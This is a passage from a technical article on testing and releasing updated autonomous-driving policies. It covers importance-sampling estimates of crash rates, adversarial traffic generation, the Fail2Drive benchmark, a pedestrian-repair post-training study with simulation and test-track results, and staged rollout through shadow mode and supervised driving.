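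Other methods use language models to write scenarios, but Do and colleagues warn that a language model may be able to describe difficult traffic without having information about the weaknesses of the policy under test. For example, a developer who asks for a hundred dangerous worksite scenarios could get only sudden cut-ins, none of which tests whether the vehicle obeys a hand-held sign.

### From finding failures to estimating their rate

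The number of failures a search finds is a poor guide to how often failures happen. Lee and colleagues stress-tested a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, from 100 starting situations and found a near mid-air collision in 18. They cite an ordinary simulation in which another version of the system had a near collision in only 0.017% of almost 6 million encounters. The stress test found no near collision in the other 82 situations, either because none was possible or because the search missed it.

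Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate a rate from deliberately hazardous tests. As before, I(x) is 1 if the policy fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise. With p(x) as the scenario's road probability, the failure rate is

R = Σ p(x) I(x).

The tester chooses another distribution, q(x), in which hazardous scenarios are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

R = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · I(x).

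This is the average of W(x) I(x) over scenarios drawn from q, where the weight W(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the scenario's road probability divided by its sampling probability. After n runs, the estimate is therefore

R̂ = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) I(xᵢ).

The estimate is correct on average as long as q(x) is above zero wherever the policy can fail on the road. Its variance is

(1/n) [Σ p(x)² I(x)/q(x) − R²],

which becomes very large if the policy fails in scenarios that are much rarer in the test than on the road.

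Suppose these are the only dangerous failures of the two policies in the invented example:

| Situation | Trips per million | Deployed policy's failures | Candidate policy's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road worker with sign | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Unlit cyclist at night | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| All other trips | 999,890 | 0 | 0 |

The developer designs the test around the deployed policy, so 99% of runs contain a road worker and the other 1% are ordinary trips. Each road-worker run has a weight of about 0.0001/0.99 = 0.000101. In 10,000 runs, the deployed policy fails about 1,980 times, which gives an estimate of

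1,980 × 0.000101 / 10,000 = 0.00002,

or 20 failures per million trips. The standard error is about 0.4 per million. Random trips would need about 120 million runs for the same precision.

The same test works badly for the candidate. The candidate fails about 396 times, giving an estimate of 4 per million with an apparent standard error of 0.2, although its true rate is 6. The 100 ordinary trips have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including an unlit cyclist. If one appeared and the candidate failed, that failure would have a weight of 100 and would raise the estimate to about 10,000 per million. This happens in one test in 5,000, so the estimate is still correct on average, but almost every test gives a rate that is too low, and the rest give one that is far too high. The apparent standard error doesn't reveal this problem because it is calculated only from the failures that the test found.

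*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose accuracy guarantee holds for a finite number of samples. It also notes that methods that search for individual failures usually cover only part of the space where failures occur.

### Why the search has to start again after a fix

The cyclist example shows the danger of reusing a search after an update. A search that learned where the deployed policy fails will concentrate on the situations engineers have just repaired, so it can miss those where the candidate fails.

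Reusing the old search also biases the comparison in the candidate's favour, just as a set made up only of the deployed policy's failures does. If the search finds 50 of the deployed policy's weak spots and the candidate shares 30 of them, the candidate appears to have 40% fewer weak spots even if it has just as many overall. The developer should search both policies with equal effort and run both on every scenario that either search finds.

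Mixing in ordinary scenarios limits how much a single heavily weighted failure can distort the estimate. If a share α of the runs comes from the normal road distribution, q(x) is at least αp(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. With 20% ordinary trips, the largest possible weight is 5, and a single cyclist failure in 10,000 runs would add 500 per million to the estimate instead of 10,000 per million. But mixing is a poor way to discover rare failures, because the test would still have only a 2% chance of including an unlit cyclist.

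To find failures that the set does not contain, the developer has to repeat the search on the candidate. If it finds the cyclist failure, the developer can run a fresh test with 40% road workers, 40% unlit cyclists and 20% ordinary trips. With 10,000 runs, this test would typically give an estimate of 6 per million with a standard error of about 0.3.

It also makes sense to test the search on failures that the developer knows about but did not use to design it. If the search finds only 6 of 10 known types in the deployed policy, then finding no failures in the candidate is weak evidence that the candidate has none.

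### Dense reinforcement learning and its successors

In a *Nature* study, Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to make importance sampling efficient. They modelled natural driving with data from vehicle studies at the University of Michigan. A neural network then set the probability that the most critical nearby vehicle would make a hostile manoeuvre, while the other vehicles drove naturally.

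They changed the traffic this sparingly because the weights multiply over time. If u_k is the traffic's manoeuvre at step k and s_k is the situation, the weight of a whole run is

W = Π p(u_k | s_k)/q(u_k | s_k).

A factor of only 1.1 at each of 100 steps would multiply to a weight of almost 14,000. Crashes were also so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning had too little to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning removes the time steps when the traffic's choices hardly affect the risk of a crash and connects the rest. In the basic experiment, it removed 99.78% of the time steps.

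That experiment used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives on average in the hostile traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic, about 2,100 times as many. These counts exclude the simulation needed to train the hostile traffic. The raw crash rate in the hostile traffic was 0.32%, about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, it matched the natural rate to within the precision of the test.

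The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each in natural traffic. The study's largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from these tests. However, the tests used a simplified traffic model, and the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so its own sensors did not have to detect them. A margin of 30% is also too wide to confirm a small improvement between two versions of a policy.

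In the study, when the network collected training data with its own current strategy, the data could leave out crashes that were hard to estimate, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues prevented this by collecting data with a fixed mixture of 1% hostile and 99% natural manoeuvres at critical moments. They also used the same traffic, without retraining it, to test a second driving model, and the estimate was still accurate and about 1,000 times faster to obtain. Developers may therefore be able to reuse a test after an update, but one successful transfer doesn't show that this will work for every repaired policy.

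The more recent methods keep the same basic approach. *TeraSim* (2025) builds it into a general traffic simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses it as a driving test for automated vehicles and reports that its natural traffic reproduces realistic crash rates and crash types. In the newer *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the hazard score of a manoeuvre is

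frequency in natural traffic × estimated chance of a crash.

The assessment estimates the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the vehicle under test. This avoids tuning the test to the deployed policy, but a learned policy can fail where people rarely do. Human drivers nearly always stop for a road worker's sign, so the invented failure could be scored as harmless. Both versions of the assessment therefore use a mixing term to limit the effect of errors in the human model.

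### Whether the crash was realistic and avoidable

A search optimises against the simulator's model of the world, so it can exploit mistakes in that model. In the aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues found near collisions in which a pilot manoeuvred against the system's instruction for several seconds before obeying it. Pilots don't normally do this, but the simulation allowed it during the pilot's reaction time. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because its estimates depend on the accuracy of the road probabilities used to compute its weights. If the traffic model makes unlit cyclists half as common as they are, the estimated rate of failures involving them will be half the true rate.

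An unrealistic scenario can still reveal a real weakness. The three vehicles that boxed in the test car may never move together like that on a road, but the crash could show that the policy always steers away from a cut-in without checking the next lane. Engineers can use such a case for diagnosis if they leave it out of the failure rate.

A realistic crash may also be impossible to avoid. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the original method tends to produce these crashes and to repeat the same kind. In one common crash, the car stopped well before a crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to the car. To find more useful failures, they added Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for calculating safe distances and for how a vehicle should respond when the distance is too small.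 A crash then counted as a failure only if the vehicle had broken these rules for more than a set share of the time.

The study sampled 1,000 action sequences from each version of the search. With the original reward, the vehicle was not at fault in most of the crashes. With the RSS reward, the vehicle responded improperly in every crash, and in most crashes it did so for over a quarter of the simulation. A separate change to the reward favoured crashes whose paths differed from those already found. The vehicle in these tests followed a simple driving formula rather than a learned policy, and its assumed reaction time was zero.

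For the road worker case, the search would need the sign rule from the pass criterion as well as RSS. As Corso and colleagues use RSS, a response is improper only when a collision is already imminent, so driving past the STOP sign on an empty road would not count as improper.

The deployed policy can help identify avoidable crashes. If it passes a scenario that the candidate fails, when other road users behave the same way, the crash was avoidable. If both policies fail, the crash may still have been avoidable because the policies may share a weakness, so engineers still need to calculate the stopping distance or try another driver. Even when no driver could have avoided the crash, braking may reduce the impact speed from 11 m/s to 3 m/s. Unavoidable crashes also belong in an estimate of the total crash rate, because they happen on real roads.

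### Fail2Drive's familiar and unfamiliar routes

The policy may also handle the repaired scenario only because it looks familiar. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other keeps the same place and traffic setup but changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing the cones from a construction site. The changes cover 17 new types of scenario, and the rules forbid training on them.

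The researchers ran seven learned driving models with three random seeds each. On average, the share of routes completed without an infraction fell by 22.8% in relative terms. These are the results for the four strongest models and a rule-based expert:

| Driver | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
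| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The expert's results show that nearly all of the changed routes are solvable. But the expert receives the simulator's true object positions, so its results don't prove that a driver with only cameras could have recognised every hazard in time. PlanT 2.0 also receives true positions and still did much worse than the expert, so poor vision cannot explain all the failures.

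Some models seem to have learned to recognize the objects that accompany a hazard rather than the hazard itself. In one construction scenario, PlanT's combined score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. A fix for road workers could create the same dependence on cones, as noted in the first section. All four models also crashed into a wall across the road, and in most cases the wall displayed a photograph of a street. TransFuser++ crashed even though its laser scanner can detect a wall regardless of the picture on it.

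Changing the appearance of stop signs caused much less trouble, and three of the four models were unaffected. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but its rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation. Fail2Drive also includes changes that a vehicle should ignore, which serve as paired controls. In one case, PlanT swerved around a mailbox that was on the centre line but not in its way.

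The benchmark is useful mainly as a model for testing whether a fix generalises. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses it this way, running one policy with the same weights on the benchmark with and without an added safety layer. Because people chose the changes, the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often unknown failures occur, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer to real roads.

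A developer could do the same with the deployed and candidate policies. Suppose the candidate raises the success rate from 80% to 96% at worksites with cones, but only from 60% to 62% at worksites without them. The candidate has probably learned to stop at worksites that look like those in its training data, so the fix would leave many of the workers it was meant to protect at risk.

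## A published fix followed from simulation to the test track

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) follows a repair from the first constructed failure to a real van on a test track. The failure is a collision with a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked vehicle.

They retrained three research models that drive from camera images. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, which add driving output to a network that already handles images and text. LAW is a planner without a language model. The starting version of each model stands in for the deployed policy.

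Post-training is further training of a finished model. A survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), describes the field as early-stage and says that most methods use their feedback offline, as a fixed dataset for a single stage. Luo, Sheng and colleagues instead ran five rounds of testing, generating data and retraining.

### Building the hidden pedestrian

The public nuScenes driving logs contain no event of this kind, so the researchers reconstructed 140 scenes from the logs with 3D Gaussian splatting, then inserted a parked vehicle and a scripted pedestrian. Each scenario has a paired control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. The policy receives identical images in both versions until the pedestrian appears.

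They split the scenes by source log, with 100 for training, 20 for a development set (their validation set) and 20 for a sealed test set. The development and sealed sets each contain 200 pairs. The split keeps each drive within one set, but the same inserted figures may appear in more than one. The library has only eight child figures, so the sealed scenarios probably reuse some from training.

A rule-based program, called the expert, provides the correct driving behaviour. It slows to 4 m/s before it reaches the parked vehicle, whether or not a pedestrian will appear. If one appears, it waits half a second, brakes to stop a metre short, and moves off once the pedestrian has crossed.

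The difficulty of a scenario depends on d, the number of seconds the vehicle would need to reach the pedestrian's path at 4 m/s once the pedestrian is visible. In that time it would cover 4d metres. The reaction delay uses 2 metres and the safety margin 1 metre, so the vehicle has to brake at

a = 4² / (2(4d − 3)) = 8 / (4d − 3) m/s².

| Time to reach the pedestrian's path | Braking needed | Scenarios in each set |
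|---|---|---|
| 1.10–1.15 s | 5.0–5.7 m/s² | 50 |
| 1.15–1.35 s | 3.3–5.0 m/s² | 50 |
| 1.35–1.60 s | 2.35–3.3 m/s² | 50 |
| 1.60–2.00 s | 1.6–2.35 m/s² | 50 |

### Choosing the data and accepting a checkpoint

The first round added 500 training scenarios and each later round added 400, all with controls. After each round, the team measured the failure rate m(b) in each difficulty band b of the development set. The band's share of the next round's scenarios was

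max(m(b), 0.05) / Σ max(m(b′), 0.05),

where the sum runs over all four bands. With failure rates of 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%, for example, the shares would be 48%, 32%, 16% and 4%.

Each round produced a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights. A checkpoint qualified only if it met these conditions:

- it braked unnecessarily in at most 10% of the checks in the development set's control scenarios;
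- it stayed stopped in at least 70% of the checks in which the pedestrian was still in the way;
- its path error on ordinary nuScenes driving was at most 10% above that of the starting version.

For AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, unnecessary braking before the pedestrian appeared also could not exceed 10%. The team chose the qualifying checkpoint with the highest collision-free rate. That checkpoint replaced the current version only if it scored higher or the current version broke the conditions. When the researchers accepted every new checkpoint instead, the fourth round lowered ReCogDrive's sealed-set score from 0.751 to 0.701.

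The team made these decisions without the sealed scenarios, but it measured ordinary path error on the full nuScenes validation split, which includes the logs behind those scenarios. The team used this error only as a limit, so the overlap probably made little difference.

### What improved on the sealed scenarios

The collision-free rate comes from an open-loop test. The researchers took up to six moments from the expert's drive, starting half a second before the pedestrian appeared, and checked whether the path the policy planned at each moment would hit the pedestrian. The rate is the share of planned paths that would avoid the pedestrian, not the share of scenarios that the policy would complete safely.

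Two other measures separate the ways of avoiding a collision. Early slowing is the share of plans on the approach that reduce speed to 4.5 m/s or less by the time the expert has slowed down. Braking response is the share of pairs in which the plan is more than a metre shorter with the newly visible pedestrian than without. These are the sealed-set results before training and after five rounds:

| Measure | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive | LAW |
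|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free rate | 0.261 → 0.579 | 0.390 → 0.765 | 0.967 → 0.791 |
| Early slowing | 0.100 → 0.575 | 0.297 → 0.631 | 1.000 → 0.872 |
| Braking response | 0.090 → 0.115 | 0.045 → 0.185 | 0.035 → 0.550 |
| Unnecessary braking in controls | 0.000 → 0.013 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 1.000 → 0.006 |
| Progress in controls, relative to the expert | 0.751 → 0.914 | 0.884 → 0.733 | 0.113 → 0.872 |

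AutoVLA and ReCogDrive improved by more than the choice of test scenes could explain. ReCogDrive's 95% interval rose from 0.358–0.426 to 0.724–0.805, and AutoVLA's from 0.214–0.311 to 0.543–0.617. The researchers calculated these intervals by resampling the 20 street scenes rather than the 1,089 individual plans, because plans from the same scene are similar. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

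Most of the improvement came from slowing before the hidden area. Even after training, ReCogDrive shortened its plan by more than a metre in only 18.5% of pairs when the pedestrian appeared. The expert slows beside the parked vehicle in both versions of a scenario, so a policy can learn to do the same without learning to react to people. The measure may understate ReCogDrive's response, because it uses the first frame in which any of three cameras shows the pedestrian, and ReCogDrive has only the front one. But LAW reached 55% on the same measure, so a much stronger response was possible.

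The collision-free rate also rewards caution that nothing in the policy's images justifies. One check in each scenario takes place half a second before the pedestrian appears, when the target and control images are identical. In the control, the expert continues at 4 m/s, and the same plan in the target scenario would usually hit the pedestrian. If it did so in all 200 scenarios, a policy that drove normally until it could see the pedestrian and then reacted perfectly would fail about 18% of the 1,089 checks and score about 0.82. A score well above that may therefore indicate overcautious driving.

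The feedback between rounds may also have helped, but the evidence is thinner. With the same number of training steps, ReCogDrive scored 0.751 when the team updated the failure rates after each round, 0.723 when it kept the first round's rates, and 0.691 when every band had an equal share. The 95% interval for the 0.751 result runs from 0.715 to 0.787, and a different training seed could change the order. With equal shares, training on all the data in a single stage did as well as training in several rounds.

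Weak reactions to pedestrians also appear outside these scenarios. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, tested six released policies, including AutoVLA, by digitally removing a pedestrian from real camera frames and comparing the plans with and without the person. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the person actually walked. The pedestrian's presence shifted the plan by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). This test was also open loop, and it often used invented vehicle speeds because the recorded vehicle was usually stationary.

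### Fixes that work only through overcautious driving

Before the repair, LAW avoided almost every pedestrian by hardly moving. Its collision-free rate of 0.967 was the highest of the three models, but it braked unnecessarily in every control check and planned to cover only 11% of the expert's distance. Training lowered its collision-free rate to 0.791 but made it drive much better, an improvement that a developer who looked only at collisions would have rejected.

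Paired controls expose the problem in testing, and they also help to prevent it in training. The researchers retrained ReCogDrive without the control scenarios and compared it with the normal version at the same stage of training:

| Measure | Trained with controls | Trained without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free rate | 0.751 | 0.944 |
| Braking response | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| Unnecessary braking in controls | 0.003 | 0.050 |
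| Progress in controls | 0.669 | 0.224 |

Without controls, every inserted parked vehicle in the training data hid a pedestrian, so the policy could avoid collisions by slowing sharply for every such vehicle. The policy reacted even less to the pedestrian than before. In the invented road-worker case, training scenarios with the sign turned to SLOW would discourage the same habit.

The overcautious version's 5% rate of unnecessary braking would also have met the study's 10% limit. That measure compares only the first half-second of each plan with the expert's and ignores differences of up to 1 m/s, so a plan that starts at normal speed and then almost stops can pass. Progress covers the whole plan, so the open-loop acceptance rule should have included a minimum for it. Even with the successful fix, ReCogDrive's progress in the controls fell from 0.884 to 0.733 over the five rounds, while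 its rate of unnecessary braking stayed at 0.1%.

Flawed training scenarios can encourage the same behaviour. The team normally discarded them, such as those where the pedestrian became visible too early or a standard detector could not recognise the figure as a person. Keeping them raised the collision-free rate from 0.751 to 0.804, but braking response fell from 0.165 to 0.095 and progress in the controls also fell.

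Yang and colleagues found a milder form of overcaution in DiffusionDrive, whose plans covered only half the distance that human drivers covered. At 8 m/s, its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases with the person in the image and 9.2% with the person removed, so most of its apparent safety came from planning short paths. AutoVLA planned about as far as a human, and its plans hit the pedestrian in 32.1% of cases with the person in the image and 29.8% with the person removed.

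US regulators use a similar control for conventional cars. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car's automatic system must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more when the car drives between two parked vehicles at 80 km/h. The standard applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029.

### When the policy controls the vehicle

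The researchers then let the policies drive in closed loop on 163 of the sealed pairs. Every half second, the simulator moved the vehicle to the first point of the planned path and gave the policy new images. The pedestrian set off when the vehicle reached a fixed position, so a policy could not avoid the encounter by arriving late. A passage counted as safe if the vehicle cleared the crossing point without hitting anything or leaving the route.

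| Model and stage | Hit the pedestrian | Safe passage | Progress in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, starting version | 35.6% | 59.5% | 0.948 |
| AutoVLA, after open-loop training | 74.9% | 22.7% | 0.978 |
| AutoVLA, after closed-loop training | 12.3% | 78.5% | 0.915 |
| ReCogDrive, starting version | 43.6% | 15.3% | 0.747 |
| ReCogDrive, after open-loop training | 9.8% | 42.9% | 0.788 |
| ReCogDrive, after closed-loop training | 4.9% | 85.9% | 0.954 |
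| LAW, starting version | 0% | 0% | 0.041 |
| LAW, after open-loop training | 0% | 22.7% | 0.985 |
| LAW, after closed-loop training | 1.8% | 42.3% | 0.962 |

Open-loop training had more than doubled AutoVLA's collision-free rate, but it raised the number of pedestrians hit in closed loop from 58 to 122. The study doesn't isolate the cause. Possibly, the retrained policy planned to slow down in the later part of its path, and the simulator replaced each plan before the vehicle got there. The policy would have passed a release gate based only on the sealed open-loop test, despite being far more dangerous in the situation it was meant to handle.

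Two rounds of closed-loop training reversed the damage. The policy drove through the training scenarios, and at each point the expert planned from wherever the policy had taken the vehicle. These plans became the new training targets, so the policy could learn to recover from its own mistakes. To qualify, a checkpoint had to keep at least 90% of its earlier progress in the controls; the open-loop rule had no limit of this kind.

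After the training, LAW hit almost no pedestrians but passed safely in only 42.3% of scenarios. In many of the others, it probably did not start moving again after stopping, since it had planned to in only 22% of the open-loop checks.

ReCogDrive achieved the best result, but it still hit the pedestrian in 8 of 163 scenarios. The rule-based expert could clear the crossing point in all of these scenarios, so impossible tests don't explain the remaining failures. A developer would need to fix these failures before release.

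### Ordinary driving and a second repair

To limit forgetting, the researchers drew 80% of the training samples from ordinary nuScenes driving. When they left this data out, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate reached 0.796, but its path error on ordinary driving rose by 41.3%. With half the samples from ordinary driving, the rate was 0.767 and the error rose by 4.3%. In the main runs, the error rose by 3.1% for ReCogDrive and fell by 13.2% for AutoVLA.

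These figures show that replay prevented a large loss. However, path error is weak evidence that ordinary driving stayed equally safe, as the PlanTF runs in *ContinualDrive* showed. The study's closed-loop tests covered only streets with the inserted parked vehicle. Luo, Sheng and colleagues did not compare the old and new policies case by case on other kinds of driving, so the number of regressions there is unknown.

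The researchers tested whether training the models to handle stop signs would undo the earlier pedestrian repair. After four rounds of stop-sign training, AutoVLA's rate of stopping correctly before the line rose from 0.215 to 0.599, and ReCogDrive's rose from 0.003 to 0.358. Their pedestrian collision-free rates fell only slightly, from 0.579 to 0.569 for AutoVLA and from 0.765 to 0.733 for ReCogDrive. Half of the generated training data came from the pedestrian scenarios, which probably helped preserve the earlier repair. The stop-sign result is less certain because the sealed set contained only ten independent approaches at two intersections where the vehicle had to stop.

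### Fifteen encounters on a test track

The team finally installed ReCogDrive in a Ford E-Transit van, without further training on real driving. In an empty car park, a rope pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle. The model controlled the van's speed, and a safety driver braked if a collision seemed likely. Three versions each drove five runs with the dummy and five controls without it:

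| | Starting version | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe passages in simulation | 15.3% | 42.9% | 85.9% |
| Safe passages on the track | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Median speed when the dummy appeared | 3.98 m/s | 2.87 m/s | 4.36 m/s |
| Median time left to the crossing point | 1.9 s | 3.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Median lowest speed in the controls | 3.62 m/s | 3.91 m/s | 3.38 m/s |

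The rise from one safe passage to four is encouraging, but chance could explain it. A two-sided Fisher exact test gives p ≈ 0.21, the probability of a difference at least this large if both versions were equally safe. With ten runs each and the same proportions, p would be about 0.02. The result also depends on when the safety driver chose to brake, and no version brought the van to a full stop for the dummy.

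The runs also appear not to have been equally difficult. Multiplying the median speed by the median time puts the van about 10 metres from the crossing point when the dummy appeared in the open-loop version's runs, and about 8 metres in the other two versions' runs. The open-loop version was travelling at 2.87 m/s when the dummy appeared, yet its lowest speed in the controls was typically 3.91 m/s. If it had slowed only because of the parked vehicle, it should have slowed about as much in the controls. Variation between runs or an early cue, such as a glimpse of the rope or board, could explain the difference.

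The version that did best in simulation passed safely in only two of five runs. The difference between two and four out of five is also well within chance (p ≈ 0.52), but this version's results on recorded track images suggest a real weakness. Its collision-free rate there was 0.645, compared with 0.989 after open-loop training alone. Luo, Sheng and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training improved the first point of the path but made the rest worse, because the simulator used only that point. The van's delay could add to the problem, because the model took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan, and by then the first point, half a second ahead, was out of date.

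The other models also became overcautious again on real images. The researchers ran AutoVLA and LAW on the recorded track images without letting them drive. After open-loop training, AutoVLA braked unnecessarily in 12.8% of the control checks, compared with 1.3% in simulation. LAW braked unnecessarily in every control check, although the same training had reduced its rate in simulation to 0.6%.

The study gives good evidence that targeted training changed how these models drove in new simulated streets. It doesn't show whether the repair works on real roads or whether the models learned to brake for a pedestrian they could see. The obstructed-pedestrian test in eCFR's Standard No. 127 would examine the second question more directly. In that test, a child dummy crosses from behind two parked cars while the test car approaches at a steady speed of 10 to 50 km/h, and the car must not touch it.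 The driver holds the speed until the system gives a warning or starts to brake, so the car cannot pass the test by slowing early. A developer could adapt this test for a learned policy by giving it control at a fixed speed and distance just as the dummy appears, and running each version enough times to distinguish a repair from chance.

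## Staged release and monitoring after the update

A candidate that passes in simulation can still fail with real brakes and sensors, and around people who behave differently from simulated ones. Developers therefore bring it to the full fleet in stages and can stop at any stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, recommends starting with offline and simulator tests, then running the new policy silently beside the existing one, then releasing it on a small scale. It advises full release only after the developer has tested monitoring and rollback (returning to the previous version). Developers of driving systems also use closed tracks and supervised driving.

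### Closed-track tests

A closed track lets engineers stage the same encounter many times with the real vehicle. These runs can reveal weak braking, poor sensor readings and delays, such as the 0.8 seconds the van in the previous section took to produce a plan. To recreate the road worker encounter, engineers could have a dummy turn its sign to STOP at a chosen distance. The 14 clean runs needed to rule out an unchanged 20% failure rate might fit into a day.

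Test tracks are also useful for situations that vehicles rarely meet on the road. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, says in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) that it uses tracks to collect data on pedestrians lying in the road. Waabi, another self-driving truck developer, describes driverless runs at its Phoenix test track in *From Closed Course to Public Roads*. These runs also test the remote systems, because staff have to start and monitor each run remotely when nobody is on board.

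However, a track has only a few junctions, and everyone on it follows a script, so clean runs there show little about other places.

### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the candidate receives live sensor data and plans a path, but the deployed policy still drives, so nobody is put at extra risk. Silent running can reveal software crashes, slow calculations and kinds of sensor data that the simulator never produced. With 500,000 trips a week, a candidate that plans to brake hard for no reason on 1 trip in 10,000 would give engineers 50 examples a week.

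*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured what this stage can add when updating the software of embodied agents, AI systems that act through a body such as a robot's. For each random seed, silent running found an average of 17 cases of one kind of behavioural change that isolated tests had missed. It also found 8 cases of unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing. The isolated tests had already caught every case where an update made the agent worse at recovering from errors. The study did not test driving, but timing faults are a plausible risk there too.

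Silent running cannot show what would have happened if the candidate had been driving. In the invented example, the fleet meets about 50 road workers with signs each week, and the deployed policy stops for 40 of them. In those 40 encounters, the candidate may plan to stop only because the vehicle is already slowing down. In the other 10, the deployed policy drives on, so only the candidate's first plans are informative, as with the recorded log.

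Silent running is therefore a form of open-loop testing on live data. Five weeks of it would cover 2.5 million trips, about as many ordinary cases as the earlier paired comparison needed to rule out a small rise in failures. But that comparison needs a pass or fail result for each policy, and silent running provides only the candidate's plans. Engineers can instead use it to find scenes where the policies disagree, then run both policies on those scenes in closed-loop simulation.

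### Supervised driving

With a safety driver on board, the candidate policy controls the vehicle in real traffic, so engineers can see how other people respond to it. The first drives may be slow. In the initial real-world tests of *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a safety layer limited a research vehicle to 15 km/h, although its policy could output speeds of up to 35 km/h. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², a vehicle stops in about 4 metres from 15 km/h and 17 metres from 35 km/h. A successful stop at 15 km/h is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle would stop in time at normal speeds.

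Supervised fleets are too small to meet many rare situations by chance. A fleet of 50 vehicles making a total of 1,000 trips a day will meet a road worker with a sign about once every ten days, so 14 encounters will take about 20 weeks. The developer can speed this up by sending vehicles to known worksites.

A safety driver who takes over early can also hide whether the candidate would have braked in time. At 11 m/s, a careful driver might take control 30 metres before the stopping point, even if the candidate would have braked in time at 25 metres. Aurora says it may replay such takeovers in simulation. Waymo argues that fully driverless operation reveals situations that human supervision "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim because few companies have driven as far without a driver, but the problem of early takeovers gives it some support.

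### How Waymo and Aurora describe their release decisions

Most public descriptions of how companies approve updates come from the companies themselves. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the company reviews safety-relevant software updates with the same kind of analysis it used before its first driverless service. Past failures enter this process through the Critic, a tool for finding poor driving. Waymo says it generates better responses to the flagged events, trains the policy on them, tests the changed policy in simulation and uses the Critic to verify the fix. It also runs candidate updates on a fixed set of collision scenarios, a practice described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022).

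The most detailed account, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), comes from Waymo employees and lists 12 criteria for a release. They include compliance with traffic rules and predicted collision rates, which Waymo compares with those of human drivers and earlier releases. Another criterion, covering improper stops and vehicles that need retrieval, should help catch an overcautious candidate. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. The specialists responsible for each method then report to a steering committee, and a safety board makes the final decision.

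In the collision tests, Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so better results in some scenarios might offset a new failure in another. Reviewers also assess escalated bugs individually, and Favarò and colleagues say single events have blocked deployments. But they give no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are or whether a particular fix met them.

Aurora describes a similar structure, in which it tests new perception software on recorded events such as debris in the road, and a board of senior leaders reviews the results and any remaining risks before a launch. According to an announcement on Business Wire, Aurora also hired the company Edge Case in early 2026 to audit its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are acceptably safe. Such an audit can find gaps in the argument, but it does not test whether a particular repair works. Motional, a robotaxi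 developer, reports in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) that it also combines simulation, track and road evidence before each new driverless milestone.

### The first driverless vehicles and rollback

A limited release shows how the candidate drives on its own in ordinary service. Favarò and colleagues describe approval as deciding both whether and how to release an update. Waymo introduces a new version gradually across its vehicles and cities under a plan fixed in advance, monitors it more closely at first, and can cap the fleet's mileage. It can also limit who rides. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* reports that the company opened rides in its newest vehicle to employees before the public.

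How much a limited release reveals depends on how often the new failure occurs. The table shows the chance that at least one new failure happens in the invented fleet:

| Frequency of the new failure | 5% of the fleet for two weeks | Whole fleet for one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million trips | 5% | 39% |

A failure on 1 trip in 10,000 would happen about 5 times in the 50,000 trips of the two-week limited release, compared with 100 times if the whole fleet had received the update. The first stage therefore protects well against common new failures. It provides little evidence about the road-worker fix, because those trips would include only about five encounters that test it.

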